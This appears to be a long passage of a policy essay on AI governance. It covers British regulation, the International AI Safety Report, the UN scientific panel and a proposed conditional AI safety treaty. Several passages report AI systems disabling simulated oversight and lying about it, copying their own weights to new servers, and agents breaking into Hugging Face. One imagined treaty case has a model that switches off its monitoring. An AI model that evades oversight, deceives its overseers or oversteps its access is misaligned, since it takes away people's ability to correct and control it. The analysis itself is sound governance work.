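The clearest findings concern cyberattacks. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of this trend, according to a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). At that rate the length grows about fivefold in a year and 28-fold in two. The trend shows how fast the capability is growing, which matters greatly for planning a law, but not how many real attacks will succeed, because that also depends on how well the targets defend themselves.

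Tests also become less useful as models improve. Two OpenAI tools defeated the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). Once models can pass the hardest test, it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one, and the institute has to build another. In October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on the gaps in its methods, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

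The institute's most influential finding was a judgement that went beyond any single test. Its directors set it out in a letter to Burnham on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and he read two passages to a committee of MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors said that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" but believed capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them.

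A government waiting for certainty could use that phrase as a reason to wait longer, but Burnham treated the letter as grounds for a "new conversation" about AI. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. This was evidence of harm outside the laboratory, which tests alone could not provide.

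### More evidence, and a new reason to wait

Burnham's government disbanded the science department in July 2026 and moved responsibility for AI to the Cabinet Office and a new business department, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026). During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute did things their operators had not intended. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

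Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her question was close to one of the conditions from 2024. In a letter to another committee later that month, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

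By October, Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, ministers said they would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to improve reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. They would also look at protecting those services from AI systems that evade human oversight, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no general power to stop them.

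In November MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The first gap in their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The government had therefore still not answered a question it had asked itself in February 2024, which was when to intervene. The committee also found that the government lacked powers to restrict or halt deployment, demand access to models, or make developers report incidents. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

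Burnham responded to the institute's letter with an international plan. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them as human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI a force for good. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI and asked the institute to publish details of possible international standards. The principles set goals for governments but do not specify a finding that would oblige anyone to act.

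Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a British law to slow or regulate frontier AI and opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. He argued that no single country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried, Constantin reports. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

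In 2023 Sunak's ministers said they did not understand AI well enough to legislate. By December 2026 the prime minister was warning of "a dangerous tipping point", and his business secretary opposed a law for a different reason, which was that Britain depended on foreign companies. More evidence of danger cannot overcome that objection and may even strengthen it, because the more powerful the models become, the more Britain stands to lose if companies withhold them.

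### The defence

The best argument for waiting is that early laws can lock in the wrong rules. DSIT warned in 2024 that even narrow rules could miss the real risks or quickly become out of date. Later events partly support this. The government was then considering training compute as one of two measures for deciding which models to regulate, but compute has since become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A law focused on the release of models would also not have covered the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a company's own tests. These examples support laws that ministers can update, as the 2024 plan for changeable thresholds would have allowed, but they also show how easily a fixed rule could have gone wrong.

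Testing also builds the expertise the state would need to enforce any AI law. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the institute to the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The institute now has more than a hundred technical experts. Without them, a regulator would have to accept most of what developers said without checking it.

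The comparison is good, but it also helps the other side. The Act of Parliament that created the factory inspectors also limited children's working hours and gave the inspectors a right to enter factories. The institute has expertise, but no comparable right of entry and no rule to enforce.

Reynolds's concern about access is serious. Officials fear that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, similarly describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is true of sales, since a company that leaves the market loses its customers there. But companies give early access to unreleased models voluntarily, and they lose little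 by withdrawing it. Byrne's committee accepts that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

Still, if ministers will not regulate for fear of losing access, companies have some power over what the government does with the institute's findings. In 2024, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation* that voluntary agreements could create "an overly deferential relationship with industry". They wanted the law to guarantee the institute's access.

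### The criticism

Whittlestone and colleagues supported the government's gradual approach, and Jess Whittlestone was advising the science department one day a week. But they thought the government's conditions for legislating were so broad that there was "no clear target for the government to aim for". They asked ministers to sharpen the conditions, explain how they would judge whether companies were keeping their voluntary promises, and set dates for checking. They also asked what would count as a "good enough" answer to each of the government's questions, since most of the questions would never have a complete answer.

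This objection is the most damaging because it holds even if the government is right to wait for evidence. A minister can reasonably say that the evidence is too weak for a law, but without a stated standard for sufficient evidence, Parliament cannot show that a new finding should have changed the answer.

Slow legislation makes the problem worse. Whittlestone and colleagues expected a law to take several years even if work began at once. If it took three, a government that started in February 2024 would have a law by early 2027, while one that waited for the institute's letter of November 2026 would not have one until late 2029. In three years, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost 150-fold if it kept doubling every five months. Such trends rarely continue so smoothly, but even with much slower growth, the law would be far out of date by the time it passed.

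Ministers had options between a complete AI law and nothing. Whittlestone and colleagues suggested starting where the need was already clear, such as reporting by developers, and using existing powers or secondary legislation where possible. Several of the gaps Byrne's committee found, including incident reporting, access for testers and protection for whistleblowers, also need process rules of the kind Casper and colleagues recommended. The government is now considering some of these measures through the cyber bill, which is quicker than starting a new bill, but it began only after the incidents of summer 2026.

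## International scientific assessments and the problem of acting on incomplete evidence

Other governments, like ministers in London, wanted evidence first. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments backed a shared scientific report on advanced AI before agreeing on any rules. They have since added a network of testing institutes and a scientific panel at the United Nations. An international trigger needs shared sources of evidence like these, because states that distrust each other are unlikely to accept a finding of danger from a single company or government. But none of the three can oblige anyone to act on its findings.

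### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025 (Bengio, 2025). That edition aimed to inform policymakers without recommending any policy, and the second edition, published in February 2026, kept to that aim.

Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. There were 96 of them in 2025 and more than 100 in 2026. Outside specialists review early drafts. Government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a combined draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, member governments approve each summary line by line. Bengio's method is faster and makes it harder for a government to weaken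 the text, but a government that has only commented on a text can still disown it.

In 2025, thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of the report's advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues list the same countries for 2026 except the United States, and Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the report. American companies still reviewed the text, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China nominated a panel member in 2026, but no Chinese developer is listed among that year's reviewers. Zhipu AI had reviewed the previous edition.

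An annual report also dates quickly. The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, and Bengio wrote in an added note that the model had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach. His team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025 to keep up. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so its account of what AI can do is now a year old.

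### The network of institutes

In November 2024 the AI safety institutes formed an international network at a meeting in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not one of them. Under the network's technical mandate, members work out how to test advanced AI, run some tests together and compare results.

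In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's open models and found that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. Under any agreement with a trigger, two competent institutes could therefore test the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it had met the trigger.

The American government soon moved away from the word "safety". According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A month later the US standards agency told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. The Commerce Department renamed its institute that June, and in late 2025 the network adopted a name referring to measurement, evaluation and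 science. The technical work can continue under any name, but neither the members nor the developer has to act on an alarming result. Proposals to make the institutes judges under a treaty would give them a very different job.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change within months, while researchers need much longer to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

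In 2025 Bengio described the dilemma slightly differently, warning that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary and that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible". The 2026 wording makes early action sound riskier and delay less final, so it is more useful to a minister who wants to justify waiting.

In 2025 Bengio also identified ways to ease the dilemma. Some companies and governments were writing rules that introduce specific measures when new evidence of risk appears, which is the evidence-triggered position. Others were asking developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well such practices reduce risk in practice, so the case for if-then commitments still rests mostly on argument.

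More research would help with only part of the problem. Developers hold much of the missing evidence, including internal test results and models more capable than any they have released. Outsiders can't easily repeat the developers' work, because the cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate. Competition also gives companies a reason to release models quickly even when the risks are well known, so new evidence may not change what they do.

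### What changed between the two editions

The table compares the two editions on the three dangers that matter most for proposed triggers.

| Danger | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI can handle tasks of low and medium complexity, and state-backed groups are exploring it | Criminal and state-backed groups use AI in real operations, but there are no reports of fully autonomous attacks |
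| Biological weapons | Evaluators preferred one model's plans to those of experts with doctorates 72 per cent of the time | One model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but studies disagree on how much AI helps novices |
| Loss of control | Broad agreement that current systems lack the necessary abilities | Current systems still lack them, but some models have disabled simulated oversight in experiments |

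The evidence on cyberattacks changed most, because it now included real use. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system working alone found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues still could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, since better detection could also explain the rise in reported cases. By November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rated the evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud as strong and the harm as substantial, based on incident records up to the end of August.

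Models' scores on biology tests rose faster than understanding of the danger. In 2024 OpenAI raised its biological risk rating for its best model from low to medium without testing whether the model helped novices. By the following year, one study had found that AI gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found little or no effect. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues appeared in the same month as the 2026 edition, too late to inform it. Some of the missing evidence may never become public, because researchers who directly test whether AI helps with weapons risk breaking national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments classify much of what they know.

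The report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. Its assessment considers whether a system has the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. In one set of experiments, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs". Some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements when questioned about it. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. Models still failed at long tasks, but the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Five months after the report appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the evidence no longer comes only from experiments.

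Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory measures are justified. Of the gaps they identify, this one is especially awkward for the evidence-triggered position. Even if governments agreed on a threshold, testers might not know when a model had crossed it, because abilities may combine in ways that nobody yet understands. The Beijing red lines on self-replication and deception have the same problem.

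Evidence has accumulated fastest for risks such as fraud, where attackers leave traces, and more slowly for those where a single failure could do the most damage, such as pathogens and loss of control. Governments that treat the amount of evidence as a measure of the danger will therefore tend to deal with fraud first.

### The argument over evidence-based policy

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors made an influential case for a high standard of evidence in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). In the passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they argued that the risks a "highly committal policy" addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They wanted researchers to classify the risks and measure how much AI adds to each. They said policymakers would also need a list of possible measures and a blueprint matching responses to different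 conditions in society.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the co-authors, gives another reason for caution in *AI Snake Oil*, written with Sayash Kapoor. They think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, because there are no past cases to check such estimates against. They therefore think policymakers should not act on speculative figures. This is a reasonable objection to false precision, but a government that declines to estimate the probability still has to choose a policy, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if the probability is low.

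The blueprint comes close to an evidence-triggered plan because it would match responses to conditions in advance, but Bommasani and colleagues did not specify those conditions. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague" and point out that a large public database of AI risks already existed, so nobody could tell whether researchers had reached the first milestone.

They also criticize the evidence itself as an unfair sample of the dangers. Microsoft never published a report explaining what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure, and companies that would face regulation employ or fund many of them. Five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not list, including a vice-president at Meta and several co-founders of AI companies. The authors later added a general note about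 unlisted affiliations. They should have disclosed these ties from the start, but the ties do not refute the argument.

Casper and colleagues also use the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth, to show how a good record can mislead. A simple calculation supports them, since nine safe flights cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 28 per cent per flight at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The fact that AI systems have not yet caused a catastrophe is similarly weak reassurance, particularly when each new model can do things that the last one could not.

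The two camps overlap. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report. A related article by Bommasani and others followed in *Science* in 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) lists twenty authors for that article, including the president of the Carnegie Endowment at the time, who had also signed the Venice statement. A person can want emergency preparations now and also want strong evidence before expensive restrictions.

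### Whether a high standard favours inaction

If a suspected danger is real, a rule that costs 1 unit might prevent 20 units of harm. Such a rule is worth adopting once the probability of the danger exceeds 5 per cent, but an official who insists on 95 per cent certainty will reject it at any probability between 5 and 95 per cent. A registration rule that costs a hundredth as much and would prevent the same harm is worth adopting once the probability exceeds 0.05 per cent.

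Bommasani and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by reserving their high standard for highly committal policies. But whether a rule is worth having depends on the danger it addresses as well as the burden it imposes. If officials demand more evidence for burdensome rules without demanding less for graver dangers, they will reject some burdensome rules that are worth having.

A high standard of evidence can also favour restriction, if developers bear the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A regulator who demanded such assurances before release would approve very few systems. A high standard therefore favours inaction only where companies may develop frontier AI by default, as they can in most countries.

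If Anthropic had required proof before protecting Claude Opus 4, even the trial by Hong and colleagues would not have provided it. The evidence on cyberattacks, by contrast, was strong in February 2026, but it had led to no binding international rule by the time governments met in Geneva that July. The standard of evidence explains part of the delay, and competition between companies and between states probably explains much of the rest.

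### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues respond to the demand for evidence by proposing process rules, such as registration and incident reporting, that would generate it. They also argue that a developer that investigates and records a danger may be worse off than one that never looks. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers because an opponent can use the documents in court, and Ford once lost a case after its staff had discussed a risk in writing. If the law required every frontier developer to keep records of such dangers, and let courts compare them with its peers' records, developers would no longer benefit from staying ignorant.

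They also defend compute thresholds as a basis for registration, because the usual price of a mistake there is some unnecessary paperwork.

Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do to establish them. The two sides are therefore closer on process rules than on restrictions. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, told China Daily that policymakers should make better understanding a priority, whatever their views on particular policies.

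China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures of this kind, including safety tests, published safety protocols and protection for whistleblowers. Bengio and colleagues think these measures may give governments better information but are too recent to judge. They should work best for misuse, because criminals and careless users cause many small incidents that regulators can learn from. If the first full instance of a danger would be a catastrophe, regulators can gather only near misses and experimental results beforehand, and people will disagree about what those mean. A reporting rule also does not ensure that whoever receives the report has the power to act, as the British committee of MPs complained in November 2026.

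### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to connect evidence to political discussion by creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Fudan University explains that the panel turns scattered research into a shared factual base, while the Dialogue is a forum for discussing policy, with sessions alternating between Geneva and New York.

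According to the United Nations, the panel has 40 members, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel covers much more than catastrophic risk, including the economy, human rights and child safety. Partly to avoid duplicating this work, Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of their own report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects such as bias and copyright.

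The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act. Bengio said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from increasingly capable AI. The panel also found that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities, according to IISD (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments, "Do not wait", in remarks published by the United Nations (2026).

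Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that such a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and weakens if it loses the balance between them. He cites climate change and biodiversity as fields where getting that balance right helped produce collective action. But such action can be slow. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments did not adopt binding emissions targets until the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

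The panel's political legitimacy was already in doubt because the United States had voted against its membership when the General Assembly approved it in February 2026. China gave the UN process more support, but had also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing from late July 2026, describes the two countries as moving further apart. US opposition weakens the plan for shared evidence because most of the leading developers are American, and a government that rejects the panel can more easily reject its findings.

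The Dialogue had modest aims. Its mandate was to discuss cooperation, share good practice and help AI contribute to development (Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). Guterres asked governments to concentrate on safety, human rights, capacity and transparency (Yang, 2026, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*). The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance (Zhang, 2026, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*). Governments that cannot test frontier models themselves benefited from access to the panel's findings. In September, however, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) found no consensus between governments and companies on the risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set them.

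The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the new co-chairs use the panel's work to set the second meeting's agenda. That would give the panel's findings some influence over what is discussed, while leaving governments free to decide whether to act on them.

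## The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that works to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, published its proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in November 2024. The treaty would put an if-then commitment into international law, obliging a government to stop a model's development if the model were found to pose an unacceptable risk. By contrast, governments could hear the UN panel's findings in Geneva without having to act on them.

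### From a pause to a condition

Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, worked as an engineer on wind turbines and electric-car charging before he co-founded it in 2021. He first called for an AI pause, in Time articles including *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction* (July 2023) and *How to Hit Pause on AI* (May 2024).

Six months later he made a different proposal in *Time*. He wrote that many people found a global pause politically unpalatable because human-level AI might still be a long way off and the technology could do a lot of good. But he argued that governments needed to have rules ready, because one breakthrough might put such AI only a few months of training away. He built on the if-then commitments that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had recommended in *Science*. Under his proposal, countries including at least the United States and China would promise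 to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. Specialised systems for climate modelling or drug discovery could continue, and he thought all models that existed at the time could too.

Barten made the political case the following May in *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, first published in the South China Morning Post. The United States and China each fear that regulating alone would give the other an advantage, and a treaty would bind both. Like Karnofsky's if-then commitments, a conditional treaty would also spare them having to agree on when dangerous AI will arrive. He wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to sign first and expected the rest of the world to follow. In a podcast interview that month, Metacast's *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), he argued that people who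 doubt AI will soon become so capable have no rational reason not to sign.

### One model under the treaty

By then Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, had turned the article into a list of provisions. They also widened the trigger for stopping a model, adding the risk of malicious use or some other malfunction to the risk of loss of control.

Suppose the AI safety institutes set a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer plans a training run thirty times that size. The cloud company that rents out the chips must verify its customer's identity and report the customer's computing use, so the authorities learn of the run. The developer must then undergo security and governance audits, which accredited private firms could carry out. Security auditors look for ways a thief could copy the model's weights. Governance auditors read the developer's risk assessments and emergency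 procedures, and interview staff about their attitudes to safety, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants.

Public bodies test the model itself at intervals the institutes approve, in this case a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. They get more access than an ordinary user. The fullest access lets them examine the weights and the signals passing through the network, and retrain the model to see what else it can do. They find nothing alarming in the first two rounds. In the third, the model sometimes switches off the monitoring software in its test environment and gives false answers about it afterwards.

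The institutes can ask the developer for a safety case. If they find the risk unacceptable, the government of the country where the training takes place must make the developer pause. Other signatories then verify the pause. They can trace chip sales through customs and financial records, and look for data centres by satellite or from their electricity use. They can also inspect sites, routinely or when they suspect cheating, much as inspectors do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states.

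Only the pause is conditional. From the day the treaty takes effect, developers above the threshold would have to accept audits and tests, and cloud companies would have to file reports, even if nobody ever finds a dangerous model. In the terms Casper and colleagues use, the treaty imposes process rules immediately and a substantive rule only if the condition is met. Testers and inspectors would therefore already be working if evidence of danger emerged.

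But this also weakens Barten's argument about sceptics. A government that expects no dangerous model for 30 years would have to open its leading companies to testers and its data centres to inspectors throughout that time. It might reasonably refuse, even if it thought a pause was very unlikely.

The scope of a pause is also unclear. In Time, Barten wanted countries to halt "any potentially unsafe training", but in the paper a state has to pause only the model that the institutes have judged. A rival two weeks behind with a similar model would have to stop under the first rule but not under the second. Alaga and Schuett addressed this problem in a 2023 scheme for companies, summarised in *Response to Coordinated Pausing*. A developer whose model fails an evaluation pauses work on it, restricts access to similar models and delays related research. Other developers pause similar work once they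 are notified. The treaty needs a comparable rule, because otherwise the first developer to report for testing could lose its lead to the next.

### Thresholds and the international laboratory

Scholefield and colleagues don't specify a threshold, but most of the other proposals they review do. The table adds a rough estimate of how many H100s (Nvidia chips widely used for AI) would be needed to reach each threshold in a month, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

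| Proposal | First threshold (FLOP) | H100s to reach it in a month | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1 | Regulation, and above 10²⁴ only an international consortium may develop models |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 100 | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models, and above 2.5 × 10²⁵ nobody may |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | Developers need a licence |
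| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | Evaluations decide whether development may continue |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Set by the institutes | Depends on the threshold | Audits and tests, with a pause if the risk is unacceptable |

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest. A student with a single chip could reach Miotti and Wasil's threshold in a month, so it would cover many harmless projects. Their draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is also partly conditional, because it would require states to develop and test infrastructure for quickly halting dangerous AI development.

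Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review theirs. Heim and Koessler, who studied compute thresholds in general, think revisions might be necessary every couple of months. Diplomats would struggle to revise a threshold that often, which is a good reason to let the institutes set it. But a government would then sign without knowing which of its companies the treaty would eventually cover.

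Miotti and Wasil, Bilge, and Cass-Beggs and others would let an international laboratory build models that nobody else may build. Scholefield and colleagues allow no such exemption but do not explain why. Barten's article suggests one reason. He doubts that a single friendly AI would necessarily stop unfriendly ones, so even a successful laboratory might not protect anyone from models built elsewhere. A simpler reason is that a system that escapes from a jointly owned laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. Some drafters favor the laboratory because it would attract signatories, but Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share in AI's benefits are more promising incentives.

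The argument for a laboratory is that someone has to do the research that would allow AI development to resume after a pause. Bilge's proposed laboratory would both build models and research AI safety. Under the conditional treaty, a pause could stop the most relevant experiments, and no institution would be responsible for continuing them safely.

### Proving danger or proving safety

A treaty that relies on tests needs a rule for unclear results, because there will be many. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the science of evaluations is immature. Rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and testers cannot anticipate every way AI might do harm. They also report disagreement about who should get the benefit of the doubt.

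Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and would start from the most persuasive evidence imaginable, such as a trial with novices, then work backwards to a test that is practical and convincing. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove safety, ideally by showing that they understand how a model reaches its conclusions. They admit that no developer can do this, and suggest that regulators might instead use broader risk assessments to keep risks below a set level.

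Both approaches have a serious drawback. Righetti's test would seldom stop a harmless model, but it could take as long as the trial by Hong and colleagues. Miotti and Wasil's ideal standard would stop every advanced model immediately, and their fallback depends entirely on where regulators set the acceptable level and how they measure it.

The treaty's provisions conflict over who bears the burden of proof. One says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which leaves the developer to show that it is safe. But states have to pause a model only if the institutes "determine" that it does pose such a risk, which shifts the burden to the institutes. In the imagined case, the model might have switched off its monitoring in 3 of 200 trials, all in an artificial setting. The institutes would hardly be convinced that the model was safe, but they might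 not be ready to declare the risk unacceptable either. Karnofsky found that Anthropic had ended up in this position, and many of the most capable models will probably lead to it too. Unless the treaty settles on one of the two wordings, it will be unclear whether states would have to pause these models.

Barten's article in Time was clearer. He would let developers continue with more general models if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, "say, 0.002% per year", which he described as the safety threshold for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues later cited a looser US nuclear goal, a yearly chance of core damage below 0.01 per cent. The two kinds of accident are hard to compare, because damage to a reactor core may hurt nobody outside the plant, whereas Barten fears that losing control of AI could end in human extinction. That outcome would justify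 a far stricter limit.

It would be hard to show that any model met even his figure. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the yearly risk was below 0.002 per cent, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure, added up across many copies of the model. Nuclear engineers can estimate such small risks by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. No comparable method exists for a neural network, so a regulator who insisted on the figure would in effect impose a halt.

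### The institutes as judges

Barten chose the AI safety institutes because they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of most developers. One reader of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a copy of his article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the title clickbait because the proposal left the institutes to work out the crucial details later. The paper addressed this objection only in part, since it specified what kinds of audit would take place but not how much risk is acceptable.

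Since 2025 the British and American institutes and their network have moved towards security and measurement, away from the role Barten had in mind. Their tests would still be useful under the treaty, but a body that can stop a company's most valuable project also needs legal authority and protection from political pressure.

The treaty would also need Chinese evaluators. Barten's 2024 article listed China among the countries with an AI safety institute. Scholefield and colleagues corrected this, noting that China had no official national institute but that researchers had identified five Chinese organisations with similar functions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory. By May 2025 Barten was arguing that the international network of institutes must admit China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations for extreme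 risks had produced results similar to Anthropic's. States that distrust each other could more easily accept a joint finding if their testers had reached it separately.

Scholefield and colleagues do not say how many institutes must agree before a state has to act, although the number would greatly affect which models are stopped. For example, ten institutes might judge models independently, each recognising a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly judging a harmless one dangerous 5 per cent of the time. If the treaty required unanimity, the institutes would stop only 11 per cent of dangerous models. If any one institute could order a pause, they would stop nearly all dangerous models but also 40 per cent of harmless ones. If the treaty required a majority of six, they would stop 97 per cent of dangerous models and almost no harmless ones.

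Real institutes would not be independent in this way, because they share methods and would not have equal access. Ziosi and others, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, expect an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction. Other institutes would have to accept its results. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, on behalf of the government with the most to lose from a pause. According to Barten, supporters of a treaty still disagree about whether a network of institutes or a single global organisation should decide. Unequal access is a reason to prefer a global organisation, although states would be even more reluctant to show it their companies' secrets.

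### Checking that a pause holds

In July 2026 the Observatory returned to the question of cheating with *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at data centres that inspectors already monitor, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that they focused mostly on the monitored sites.

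Koopmanschap and Barten think states could manage those sites with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of the work a developer has declared. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power. New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

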